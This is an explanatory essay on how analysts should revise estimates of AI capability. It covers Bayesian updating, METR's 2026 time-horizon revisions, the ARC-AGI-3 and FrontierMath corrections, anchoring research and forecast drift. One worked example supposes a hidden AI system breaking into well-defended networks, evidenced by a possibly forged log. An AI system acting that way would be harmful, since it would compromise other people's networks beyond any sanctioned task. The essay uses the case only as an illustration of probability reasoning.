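Economists face a related problem because governments publish a first figure for economic output quickly and revise it as more data arrive. In 1986, Gregory Mankiw and Matthew Shapiro asked whether revisions to US gross national product removed "noise" or added "news". Revisions remove noise if the first figure is the final one plus a random error. Unusually high first figures then tend to be revised down, so the revision is partly predictable. Revisions add news if the first figure is already the best forecast from the data available, in which case only new information can change it and nobody can predict the direction. Mankiw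 and Shapiro concluded that the revisions were mostly news.

A raw test result for an AI model is closer to the noisy kind, because evaluators usually publish what they measured without adjusting it towards what they expected. A surprisingly high result is therefore more likely to be revised down than up. The analyst in the example had allowed for this by estimating 8 hours when the test result was 16.

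### When the evidence itself is uncertain

Bayes' rule in its basic form assumes that the analyst knows what the evidence is. Often that is uncertain too, for instance when an anonymous account posts what may be a forged security log. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases in the 1960s:

new probability of H = P(H if E) × q + P(H if not E) × (1 − q)

H is the hypothesis, E is the uncertain evidence, and q is the forecaster's current probability that E is true. Suppose H is that a hidden system can break into well-defended networks, which the forecaster thinks is 20% likely, and E is that a break-in with signs of the system really happened. As in the first example, H has a probability of 50% if E is true and about 11% if E is false. If the forecaster is 70% sure that E is true, then q is 0.7 and the new probability of H is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 11%, or about 38%.

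If an expert's doubts later reduce the forecaster's confidence in the log to 40%, the same formula gives 26%. Jeffrey's rule already includes the replacement rule, because the new value of q replaces the old one and the forecaster doesn't start from the 38%.

If the log turns out to be a forgery, q returns to its value before anyone posted the log, which is 24% with these figures, and the probability of H goes back to 20%. Setting q to zero, which would make the probability of H 11%, would be a mistake because a forged log isn't evidence that no break-in took place.

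The rule applies only if the 50% and the 11% stay fixed while q changes. They would change if, say, the person who exposed the forgery also showed that the system had failed every hacking test.

### METR's two revisions of early 2026

#### The new task suite

In January 2026, METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with more tasks and different software for running them. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only five of the 31.

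| Model | Old 50% horizon | New 50% horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

None of these models had changed. METR had corrected some faulty tasks, but it thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The revision was therefore mainly a change of method. METR also ran old tasks on the new software to separate the effect of the software from that of the new tasks. On those old tasks, o3's horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes, so the new tasks must have raised the estimate by more than the software lowered it.

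An analyst should replace all the old horizons with the new ones at once, because comparing GPT-4's old horizon of 5.4 minutes with GPT-5's new one of 214 minutes would mix two scales. Averaging the old and new horizons would wrongly treat them as separate tests. The new suite kept 155 of the old tasks, 102 of them unchanged, so the new figures already include much of the old evidence.

The rate of progress needed the most revision. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days. The new figures show about 1.3 more doublings between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-5, half because GPT-4's horizon was revised down and half because GPT-5's was revised up. Extending the old trend from Claude Opus 4.5 gives a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of work, in March 2028. The new figures move that date to September 2027. The doubling time since 2019 stayed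 at 196 days, but METR hadn't re-tested the oldest models and used their old horizons.

Forecasts that used METR's figures should have changed too. In 2025, Ho and colleagues used METR's older data to convert their capability scores into time horizons. By extending the trend in capability, they forecast a horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Five models have a capability score in their paper and both an older and a revised horizon from METR. Among these, the revision is generally larger for more capable models. Extending that pattern to the capability expected in 2028 multiplies the forecast by about six, to roughly two years. This calculation is crude because it extrapolates far beyond the strongest of the five models, but it shows how a 55% revision to a recent reading can lead to a much larger revision in a forecast that depends on the slope of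 the trend.

Old estimates can remain even on the evaluator's own site. After an update in May, the FAQ in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still gave GPT-5 the old horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes instead of the January figure of 3 hours and 34 minutes.

#### The mistake in the curve fit

On 3 March, METR corrected an error in its curve-fitting program, which had included a penalty on steep curves (regularization) that made every fitted curve too shallow (METR 2026). The strongest models succeed on most of the tasks in the suite, so their 50% point lies near or beyond the longest tasks, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. The penalty had therefore raised the 50% horizons of strong models. It had also tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and the 80% horizons of nearly all models.

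The fix reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and left Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours and 59 minutes. METR had first published that model's horizon on 20 February, so the uncorrected figure stood for only 11 days. Anyone who had quoted it should have replaced it, but few conclusions depended on the difference. A cut of 20% is about a third of a doubling, while the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a full doubling in either direction. The trend also hardly changed. If the horizon of the newest model in the series since 2024 fell by 20% and that of the oldest stayed the same, the doubling time would rise from 89 to about 93 days.

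METR then tested other reasonable ways of fitting the data, and most of them also lowered the 50% horizons of recent models. It found, for example, that errors in the human times probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are. Without the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a few of them. METR hasn't adopted these changes, but if most plausible revisions would lower the estimate, an analyst's best estimate for Opus 4.6 should already be somewhat below 12 hours.

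The possible corrections overlap. Allowing for noise in the human times cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, and giving all models the same slope cut it by about 30%. Applying both cuts in turn would give 5.3 hours, but METR got 7.9 hours when it made both changes in one calculation, because much of each cut corrected the same distortion. METR also warned against relying heavily on its noise adjustment, since the true reduction could be anywhere from nothing to 60%.

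### The rescoring of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, the scoring program divides a human player's number of actions on each level by the model's and squares the result. If the person took 10 actions and the model took 100, the model scores 1%. At first, the person in this comparison was the second-best of about ten members of the public.

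In April 2026, ARC Prize changed its baseline to the median player on each level and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the old baseline rewarded luck, because an early guess in one game could make it impossible to finish in the lowest number of actions. Under the old maximum, a player who easily beat the baseline on almost every level also couldn't make up the marks lost on one poor level.

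The best score reported for the benchmark's launch rose from 0.37% to 0.50%, but the two figures belong to different models. In the March version of the paper, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37% and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.25%. In the April revision, Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, double its earlier score, although the model was the same. Because the formula squares the ratio of human to AI actions, a human baseline with 41% more actions would be enough to double the score.

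ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists new versions of several games alongside the new scoring rule. *Workspace Optimization* (2026), a paper about an agent that plays these games, counts fifteen new versions. A difference between scores from before and after the change may therefore reflect the new games and scoring as well as the player's skill.

ARC Prize called the overall effect marginal, at about half a percentage point for both humans and AI. But Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.25% to 0.50% even though the model hadn't changed. On a benchmark of slope 1, an analyst who treated the two scores as successive readings would have inferred a gain of 0.7 units of capability, or about 15 months of progress at the pace Ho and colleagues measured.

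Under the revised scoring rule, the best models still scored below 1% at launch. Gemini no longer leads, though its lead was probably too small to mean much. The revision affects high scores most. If the median player needs 41% more actions than the second-best, a model that matches the median player on every level would have scored 50% under the old rule and scores 100% under the new one. A later claim that a model has reached human level on ARC-AGI-3 therefore means that it is as efficient as a typical player, which is easier than matching the second-best of ten.

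### The errors in FrontierMath

The revision of FrontierMath mostly corrected mistakes. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid. A month later, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

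Between the two announcements, an analyst knew that many scores were too low but not by how much. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's article that relies partly on secondary leaderboards, reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on Tier 4, the hardest part. Suppose the analyst thought 85% of the flags were valid. About 28% of the problems would then be faulty, and if the model got no credit for those, it would have solved 49% of the sound ones. This estimate loosely follows Jeffrey's rule, since it gives the flags partial weight and the analyst can replace it when the review is complete.

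The review found errors in 40% of Tier 4, which raises the estimate for GPT-5.5 to 59%. The model scored 72.5% on the corrected problems, according to Digital Applied. Google's AI co-mathematician scored 48% on the old version, which implied 80% on the new one, but it scored about 76%. The corrected tier has only 43 problems, so chance could explain both differences between estimate and score. The Google system's lead over GPT-5.5 also shrank from about 13 points to 3, though it had run without the limits on computation that applied to other models.

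Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch AI's posts, describes the rankings as broadly similar after the correction, so conclusions about which model was better at mathematics needed little change. Estimates of how much mathematics the models could do needed much more revision. Because 40% of Tier 4 was faulty, a score in the fifties was close to the ceiling of about 60%, though it had seemed to leave plenty of room for improvement. Anyone who had cited GPT-5.5's 35% as evidence that most research-level problems were still beyond it should have withdrawn the claim.

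The effect on a capability index should be much smaller if the index handles the two versions properly. If an analyst treated them as the same test with a slope of 1, GPT-5.5's rise from 35% to 72.5% would look like almost three years of progress. Epoch AI lists them as separate benchmarks, so the fit can assign the new version a lower difficulty. If a model has scores on both, the index uses only the new one. Models tested only on the old version stay in the index with their rescaled scores, which adds some error.

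## How a first estimate biases later ones

An analyst can know the rule for replacing a corrected figure and still not follow it, because by then the first figure has often shaped what they expect and which evidence they looked for. Psychologists have studied this since the 1960s, mostly by asking students about everyday facts, but sometimes by testing doctors, lawyers and intelligence analysts on tasks from their own fields.

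### The pull of a number

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. Each participant first watched the experimenter spin a wheel numbered from 0 to 100, and said whether the true figure was higher or lower than the number it stopped on. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw a 10 and 45% among people who saw a 65. Paying people for accurate answers didn't reduce the effect.

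A rough measure of the anchors' effect is the gap between the two estimates divided by the gap between the two anchors, which here is 20/55, or 36%. It would be 0% if people ignored the wheel and 100% if they repeated its number.

Anchoring has replicated well, unlike many psychological findings from that period. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues put four anchoring questions from a 1995 study by Jacowitz and Kahneman to 6,344 people in 36 groups. The questions included the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago. The effect appeared for every question in every group. Estimates after high and low anchors differed by 1.17 to 2.42 standard deviations, depending on the question. If the answers were normally distributed, a random person given the high anchor would make a larger estimate than a random person given the low one 80% to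 96% of the time.

Those figures probably overstate the bias. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* describes the original study, in which students judged whether each quantity was more or less than the anchor. Klein and colleagues instead told people, for example, that the distance from San Francisco to New York was longer than 1,500 miles, or that it was shorter than 6,000. Both statements are true, so participants were right to use them.

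*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, puts the average effect at 0.825 standard deviations, which corresponds to 72% in the same comparison. The effect remained large after a correction for unpublished failures, but it was smaller, and sometimes absent, when the anchor was a random number. *Anchoring in economics*, which combines 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for things, also found a weaker effect than the early studies did. The wheel experiment is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect. Most of the evidence concerns numbers that people have some reason to take seriously, as they do with nearly any published estimate.

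#### Anchoring on one's own first guess

The anchor can also be a number that people produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 512 for 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 and 2,250 for the same numbers in the opposite order. The right answer is 40,320. The students seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by far too little.

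The same habit can make error ranges too narrow. When people give a range they are 98% sure contains the true value, the value falls outside it about 30% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start from their best guess and don't move far enough from it in either direction.

Tversky and Kahneman compared two ways of asking people about their uncertainty, using 24 quantities such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. One group named values that they thought the truth had a 10% chance of lying beyond, or odds of 9 to 1 against. A second group saw the first group's median values and stated the odds themselves, and their median answer was only 3 to 1. Events that the first group put at 10% happened 24% of the time, while events that the second group put at 34% on average happened 26% of the time. An analyst who wants a realistic range can therefore ask colleagues how likely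 the true value is to exceed certain thresholds, instead of asking for a best guess and a margin around it.

### Why people stay near an anchor

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start at the anchor and adjust too little. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich later proposed a version in which people move away from the anchor in steps and stop at the first value that seems plausible. If someone finds anything from 20% to 45% plausible for the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries, they will stop near 20% when they start from 10%, and near 45% when they start from 65%.

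On this account, people with less time should stay closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested that prediction in four preregistered studies with 898 participants and found no effect of time in any of them. The first study was a weak test because people who had about two minutes to estimate the lengths of 30 rivers mostly finished only 12 to 17, so they spent roughly as long on each river as people without a limit. They didn't report feeling more hurried either. The fourth study is more convincing because it limited the time for each question. It found the usual anchoring effect, which was no stronger under time pressure.

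A second explanation is selective recall, which psychologists call selective accessibility. Someone who considers whether the share could be 65% thinks of facts that fit a high number, such as how many African countries became independent in the 1960s. Those facts are still in mind when they make their own estimate. *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* calls this one of the main explanations of anchoring. However, *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory* (Harris, Blower and colleagues, 2019) reports five experiments, four with a test that was supposed to detect selective recall and one with another method. None found evidence of it, although anchoring itself remained robust.

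*The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2017) offers a third explanation. Thinking takes time, so a sensible person stops adjusting when the next step isn't worth the effort, which leaves their estimate biased towards the anchor. Suppose the anchor is 40 units from the estimate they would reach with unlimited thought, and each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance. If they lose 1 point for each unit of error and 2 for each step, the first step saves 8 points by reducing the error, and the seventh saves 2.1. The eighth would save only 1.7, so they stop 8.4 units short. If they lost 4 points for each step, they would stop after four steps, 16.4 units short.

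In two further experiments, Lieder and colleagues found that people adjusted less when the penalty for taking time was higher, and more when the penalty for errors was higher. This held whether people chose the anchor themselves or the experimenter provided it. Röseler and colleagues object that these experiments differed so much from the usual design that it is unclear whether they measured anchoring.

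*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, varied several conditions at once to compare the theories. The results fitted insufficient adjustment better than selective recall. A second mental task strengthened anchoring, as the effort account would predict. But rewards for accuracy had little or no effect, and they should matter if people stop adjusting early only to save effort. Lieder and colleagues cite experiments in which rewards helped people who knew which way to adjust, but in the metastudy, telling people the direction also made little difference.

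None of the three explanations fits all the results. In practice, higher stakes and a reminder to think carefully are unlikely to remove an anchor's effect.

### Other ways of changing one's mind too little

*Under-reaction* means changing an estimate less than new evidence warrants, whatever the cause. Anchoring is one cause, and psychologists have studied three others with different experiments.

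#### Conservatism

In the 1960s, Ward Edwards and his colleagues studied how people revise probabilities. In a typical experiment, one bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue ones, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random, draws 12 chips, replacing each one, and gets 8 red and 4 blue. Most people then put the probability that the bag is the mostly red one at 70% to 80%.

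Each red chip multiplies the odds in favour of the bag with more red chips by 7/3, and each blue chip cancels one red. The four remaining red chips give odds of (7/3)^4, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 97%. A single red chip would justify an answer of 70%. Edwards concluded that people needed two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation should have changed them, and he called this *conservatism*.

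People under-react to some evidence, but a striking result from a few observations can move them more than stronger evidence from many. Tversky and Kahneman describe an urn in which two thirds of the balls are one colour and one third are another. Most people consider 4 red balls out of 5 much better evidence of a mostly red urn than 12 out of 20, though the odds are 8 to 1 for the small sample and 16 to 1 for the large one. If the striking result comes first, it makes a bad anchor, and conservatism then slows the correction.

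#### Belief that survives the loss of its evidence

Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard (1975) asked people to distinguish real suicide notes from invented ones. The experimenters told some participants that they had got 24 of 25 right and others that they had got only 10. They then explained that they had chosen these scores in advance, regardless of the answers. Even so, people given the high score still rated their own ability higher than people given the low score did.

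The participants had lost their only evidence, so they should have returned to what they believed before. One likely reason they didn't is that they had already explained the score to themselves, for instance by recalling that they were good at reading people, and that explanation still seemed true without the score. In a second experiment, the effect mostly disappeared when the experimenters also explained how such beliefs persist.

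#### The continued influence of corrected information

Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994) gave people a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said a closet had contained oil paint and gas cylinders. A later report corrected this, saying the closet had been empty. Most readers could recall the correction, but when asked why there had been so much smoke or what might have caused an explosion, many still mentioned the paint and gas.

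Readers in this experiment knew the statement was wrong but still used it, because it explained the rest of the story and they had no other explanation. When Johnson and Seifert supplied another cause, evidence of arson, people relied on the paint and gas much less. A correction therefore works better when it also explains what the original figure got wrong. Saying that a score was too high because a fifth of the answers had leaked gives readers a replacement for the old account, which they don't get if they are told only that the score has been withdrawn.

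A first report can reasonably keep some influence after it is corrected, since corrections are sometimes wrong. A reader who thinks there is a 10% chance that the first report was right should keep a little of the original belief. But it is still a mistake to accept the correction and then reason as though one had never read it.

### Experts

Lieder and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, conclude that expertise reduces anchoring but doesn't eliminate it. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987) let estate agents in Tucson inspect a house and gave them the usual documents, changing only the listing price. The agents' valuations shifted by 41% of the difference between the listing prices, compared with 48% for business students.

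Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack (2006) had German legal professionals read about a shoplifter and then roll dice, loaded to give 3 or 9, to set the number of months the prosecutor demanded. In an earlier experiment, Mussweiler, Strack and Tim Pfeiffer (2000) took an old car to mechanics and dealers, mentioned a price and asked what the car was worth.

| People | What they estimated | Anchors | Typical estimates | Pull of the anchor |
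|---|---|---|---|---|
| General participants | African share of the United Nations | 10% and 65% | 25% and 45% | 36% |
| Estate agents | Value of a house | $65,900 and $83,900 | $67,811 and $75,190 | 41% |
| Legal professionals | Sentence for shoplifting | 3 and 9 months | 5.3 and 7.8 months | 42% |
| Mechanics and car dealers | Value of a used car | 2,800 and 5,000 marks | 2,520 and 3,563 marks | 47% |

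The rows don't allow a fair comparison of experts with other people, because the questions differ and a listing price is better evidence than a wheel spin. The dice result is the most troubling, since the participants had thrown the dice themselves. It comes from a single small experiment, but Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* summarizes a meta-analysis that also found anchoring in legal decisions, though its strength seems to depend on the situation.

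#### Intelligence analysts

Intelligence analysts, like people estimating an AI system's capabilities from outside, must use partial and sometimes deceptive evidence to judge something they can't inspect. Richards Heuer, who spent his career at the CIA, argued in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) that an analyst who takes over a subject tends to anchor on the predecessor's estimate. He also thought that analysts who revise their own estimates usually change them too little.

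Heuer relied mainly on experiments with other people. In one from 1964, Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter showed people blurred photographs that slowly came into focus. People who started with a very blurred picture needed a sharper image to recognize it than people who started with a clearer one, even though the early viewers had seen everything the late viewers saw and more. Bruner and Potter thought the early viewers had formed wrong guesses and had trouble giving them up. Heuer compared them to analysts who follow a situation from its first confusing signs and may notice a change later than a newcomer would.

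Fewer studies have tested analysts directly. In 2014, Valerie Reyna and colleagues gave 36 US intelligence agents identical choices, worded in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. The wording swayed the agents more than it swayed college students. This shows that professional experience doesn't protect analysts from every bias caused by how information is presented, though the experiment didn't test anchoring.

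David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) examined 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found them accurate on the whole. Their main fault was that the probabilities weren't extreme enough. Conservatism would produce that pattern, but so would deliberate caution by analysts who expect more blame for a confident forecast that proves wrong than for a vague one that proves right. Heuer's claim about inherited estimates is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it comes mostly from studies of estate agents, lawyers and students.

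### How a label differs from a number

An initial number biases later estimates towards it, but further readings can still correct them. A label such as "heart failure" or "cheap imitation" can also determine which readings the analyst looks for next, so an analyst who starts with the wrong label may never find the evidence that would correct it.

*Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) found signs of anchoring in the emergency departments of US veterans' hospitals. The study covered 108,019 visits by patients with congestive heart failure who arrived short of breath. Heart failure can cause this, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a dangerous blood clot in the lungs. Before the doctor saw the patient, a nurse recorded the reason for the visit, and mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of cases. All the patients had the condition, so mentioning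 it added nothing to the diagnosis already in their records.

| Outcome, adjusted for differences between patients | Note mentioned heart failure | Note did not |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor tested for an embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time until that test | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Doctor ordered a BNP test, commonly used to assess heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Embolism found during the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% |
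| Embolism found within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The 30-day figures suggest that patients in the two groups were about equally likely to have an embolism. But doctors found only about one in 15 of the eventually diagnosed embolisms during the visit when the note mentioned heart failure, compared with one in five when it didn't. The extra BNP tests could not make up for this. BNP is often high in people with long-standing heart failure and can also rise after an embolism, so a high result is consistent with heart failure but does little to rule out an embolism.

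Nurses don't write these notes at random. JournalFeed's *Anchoring* points out that patients with the label differed from the others in several ways, including past admissions for heart failure, and that doctors order some of the tests counted here for reasons other than a suspected embolism. Ly and colleagues also mention that patients may have told the doctor they were having another episode of heart failure, in which case the doctor may have anchored on the patient's account.

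The label could have contained real information about risk. The 95% interval for the difference in 30-day embolisms runs from 0.23 percentage points lower for labelled patients to 0.36 points higher. At the lower end, labelled patients would have had about a fifth less risk, but doctors tested them a third less often. So the information in the label doesn't seem to explain the whole drop in testing, at least if doctors should test in proportion to risk. Unrecorded symptoms might explain some of the rest. The study is good evidence that doctors look for evidence differently when a patient has a label, and weaker evidence that the label causes the difference.

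An analyst can often correct a wrong number by replacing it and recalculating, but after removing a wrong label, the analyst also has to ask which tests nobody ran while it was in place. Ly and colleagues suggest giving doctors the symptom, "shortness of breath", and leaving the diagnosis to them. Similarly, an analyst can record what a system did before recording what kind of system it seems to be.

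### When staying near the first figure is right

Much of what psychologists call anchoring may be a sensible use of information. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, gives the example of asking whether Elvis Presley was older or younger than 75 when he died. Listeners may reasonably assume that the questioner chose 75 for a reason. Likewise, the price of a three-bedroom house is a reasonable starting point for valuing the four-bedroom house next door.

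Collins criticizes a study by Charvi Rastogi and colleagues in which people predicted whether students would pass a course. The experimenters said that a computer model was 85% accurate, although its real accuracy was about 60%. People who saw its predictions did worse than unaided people when the model was wrong, and the researchers attributed this to anchoring bias. But the same people did much better when the model was right. They could have avoided the errors only by ignoring advice they had good reason to trust. Collins thinks the more common problem is that people adjust a model's predictions too much. In another experiment, some participants who could adjust a statistical model's forecasts made them less accurate.

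Precision weighting, the rule for combining independent readings, determines how much weight the first figure should get. If the first figure has the same standard deviation as everything the analyst has learned since, it should get half the weight, and a pull of 40% would be too weak. If its standard deviation is twice as large, it should get 20%, and a 40% pull would be too strong. A number from a wheel or a pair of dice should get none. The Tucson agents are harder to judge because they didn't know the experimenters had altered the listing price, and listing prices are a useful guide in their ordinary work.

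In the metastudy, less informative anchors had less effect, and knowledgeable people were influenced less. This suggests that a good part of the laboratory effect comes from people reasonably treating the anchor as information, so it would be a mistake to assume that every estimate near an earlier one is biased. But this can't explain why random numbers sometimes have an effect too, or why people keep using a figure after they have accepted that it was wrong.

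Collins's examples also favour the anchor, because a statistical model with a decent record deserves a lot of weight, much more than an early estimate from a few observations.

An analyst can check for anchoring by asking what the estimate would be if the oldest result had arrived today, after all the others. Under Bayes' rule, a fixed set of results gives the same estimate in any order, so if the analyst's estimate would be noticeably different, the analyst is anchored.

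### Which remedies work

#### Estimating before seeing other people's figures

An analyst who writes down an estimate before reading other people's estimates can't have anchored on them. When everyone in a group does this, their errors also stay more independent. Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions over several rounds. When the students could see one another's answers, their estimates became more alike and they became more confident, but the group's average didn't become clearly more accurate.

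The drawback of asking people for independent estimates is that they then anchor on their own. In experiments on advice, people who have already answered a question typically move only about 30% of the way towards another person's answer, even when that person is equally well informed and they should move halfway. Independent estimates therefore help most when someone combines them by a fixed rule, such as a plain average, instead of asking each person to reconsider.

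An analyst who has already seen the published figure can't use this remedy either. A colleague who hasn't seen it can make the estimate instead, from the evidence with the earlier numbers removed.

#### Considering the opposite

In the used-car experiment, Mussweiler and colleagues asked some of the mechanics and dealers to say why the suggested price might be wrong before giving their own valuation. This reduced the gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor valuations from 1,043 marks to about 350, or from 47% to 16% of the difference between the two suggested prices. Charles Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston had found in 1984 that people judged evidence on the death penalty more evenly when told to consider the opposite result. Simply telling them to be fair and unbiased worked less well.

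Mussweiler and colleagues designed their version to counteract selective recall, a mechanism for which Harris and colleagues later found no evidence. The remedy doesn't depend on that theory, since thinking of reasons against a price may simply make people adjust further. The metastudy and *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* both found that attempts at debiasing reduce anchoring, so this is one of the better-supported remedies, and it takes only a few minutes. But it can also lead people away from a first figure that was right, so the reasons need to be good.

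#### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Heuer developed a more elaborate method, the *analysis of competing hypotheses*. The analyst lists all the plausible explanations across the top of a table and all the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. Evidence that fits every explanation doesn't help the analyst choose between them. The analyst prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it.

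The method should help with labels because it requires the analyst to write down alternatives. Intelligence agencies taught it for years before researchers tested it properly, and the test results have been disappointing.

- Paul Lehner and colleagues (2008) asked 24 people to assess possible causes of an explosion on a US battleship. The method reduced their tendency to favour an early hypothesis, but only among people without professional experience of analysis.
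- Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) compared analysts who had just learned the method with colleagues who hadn't. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probabilities were slightly less accurate.
- In a related paper, Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel (2019) examined the written work of 50 analysts. Those trained in the method skipped some of its steps. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent.
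- Martha Whitesmith (2019) found no significant effect on confirmation bias or on the influence of the order in which evidence arrived.

These experiments were small and the participants had little practice, so the results don't show that the method never helps. But its simplest form is also flawed because it counts inconsistent items but ignores their strength. Suppose two items count against one explanation, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.8, and one item counts against another with a ratio of 0.05. The method ranks the second explanation higher because it has fewer inconsistent items, even though the evidence has cut its odds to a twentieth of their earlier value and the first explanation's odds only to about two thirds.

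Mandel and colleagues got much better results by adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that those for competing explanations added up to 100%, then averaging the adjusted probabilities across analysts. Together these steps reduced the average error by 61%. Listing the alternatives is still useful for deciding what evidence to seek, but the final probability shouldn't come from the table.

#### Frequent small updates

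Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2020) studied how forecasters changed their minds in a four-year tournament with over 400,000 predictions on almost 500 questions about world events. The most accurate forecasters updated often and in small steps. The less accurate ones tended either to confirm their first forecast or to leave it alone for a long time and then change it a lot.

This is the largest body of evidence on updating outside the laboratory, but most of it is correlational. Forecasters who made small changes also tended to start with better forecasts, so they had less to correct. Frequent updaters read more and were more open-minded, which could have improved their accuracy in other ways. The effect of training is better evidence, because the tournament assigned training at random. Trained forecasters made smaller updates, and this accounted for part of their gain in accuracy.

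Frequent updating doesn't correct conservatism if each update is too small. Suppose ten independent pieces of evidence arrive, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Starting from even odds, the probability should reach 98%. A forecaster who makes only a third of the warranted change in log-odds each time will finish at 79%. Small updates are right when the new evidence is weak, as it usually was in the tournament. But when an evaluator withdraws a figure or finds a large error in it, the estimate may need a large change all at once.

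None of these studies tested the more direct remedy for that case, which is to recalculate with the replacement rule. The old estimate may still influence which readings the analyst includes in the recalculation and how much weight each one gets.

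## Anchoring in estimates of AI progress

No published controlled experiment seems to have tested anchoring in estimates of what AI systems can do. Such an experiment would show randomly chosen analysts different first figures for the same model and compare their conclusions. The available evidence comes from forecasts people made for other purposes, and each error in them has at least one possible cause besides anchoring.

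### The revision test

A forecaster who uses all available evidence can't predict the direction of their next revision. If they expect to raise the forecast next month, they should raise it now. *Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) turned this principle into a test. Under its weaker standard of efficiency, a forecast's revisions and errors should be uncorrelated with its past revisions. An analyst can run the test with only a record of old forecasts, without knowing what evidence the forecaster had.

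Nordhaus applied the test to forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, successive revisions were positively correlated, so an upward revision tended to precede another one. Under-reacting to new evidence produces this pattern. Suppose someone expects a model to score 40% on a benchmark, and new evidence justifies a forecast of 56%. If they close only half of the remaining gap each month, their next three forecasts will be 48%, 52% and 54%, and anyone who has seen the first two revisions can guess the third.

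A group's forecast can fail the test even if none of its members under-react. Suppose news justifies moving a date by nine months, and each month a third of the members who haven't yet revised their forecasts move them the full nine months. The average then moves by 3 months, then 2, then 1.3. The test also needs many revisions, because two in a row will go the same way half the time by chance.

### Why arrival dates drift

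Users of the forecasting website Metaculus predict when "weakly general AI", defined by a fixed set of tests, will arrive. Their median forecast moved from April 2027 to November 2027 and then to August 2028, where it stood in July 2026. Both revisions were towards a later date, which looks like under-reaction to disappointing progress.

A forecaster's median date for an event moves later whenever time passes without the event happening. Suppose that in January 2026 a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening in each of the next ten years. The median date is the start of 2031. If the event doesn't happen in 2026, nine equally likely years remain, and the median moves to the middle of 2031, even if the forecaster made no mistake and received no other news.

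The forecaster could not have used this drift to improve the first forecast. There was a 10% chance that the event would happen in 2026, on average in the middle of the year, and a 90% chance that the expected date would move to mid-2031. The weighted average of these two dates is the start of 2031, which was the original expected date. A series of forecasts for an event that still hasn't happened leaves out the cases where it happened early, so the expected date drifts later even if the forecaster is perfect.

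The size of the drift depends on the forecast. If the yearly chance of the event never changes, the median moves one year later for each year that passes without it. It should move further if the forecaster is unsure of the yearly chance, because each year without the event suggests that the chance is low. Metaculus's median moved by 16 months. If the readings cover about 16 months, the drift could explain the whole change.

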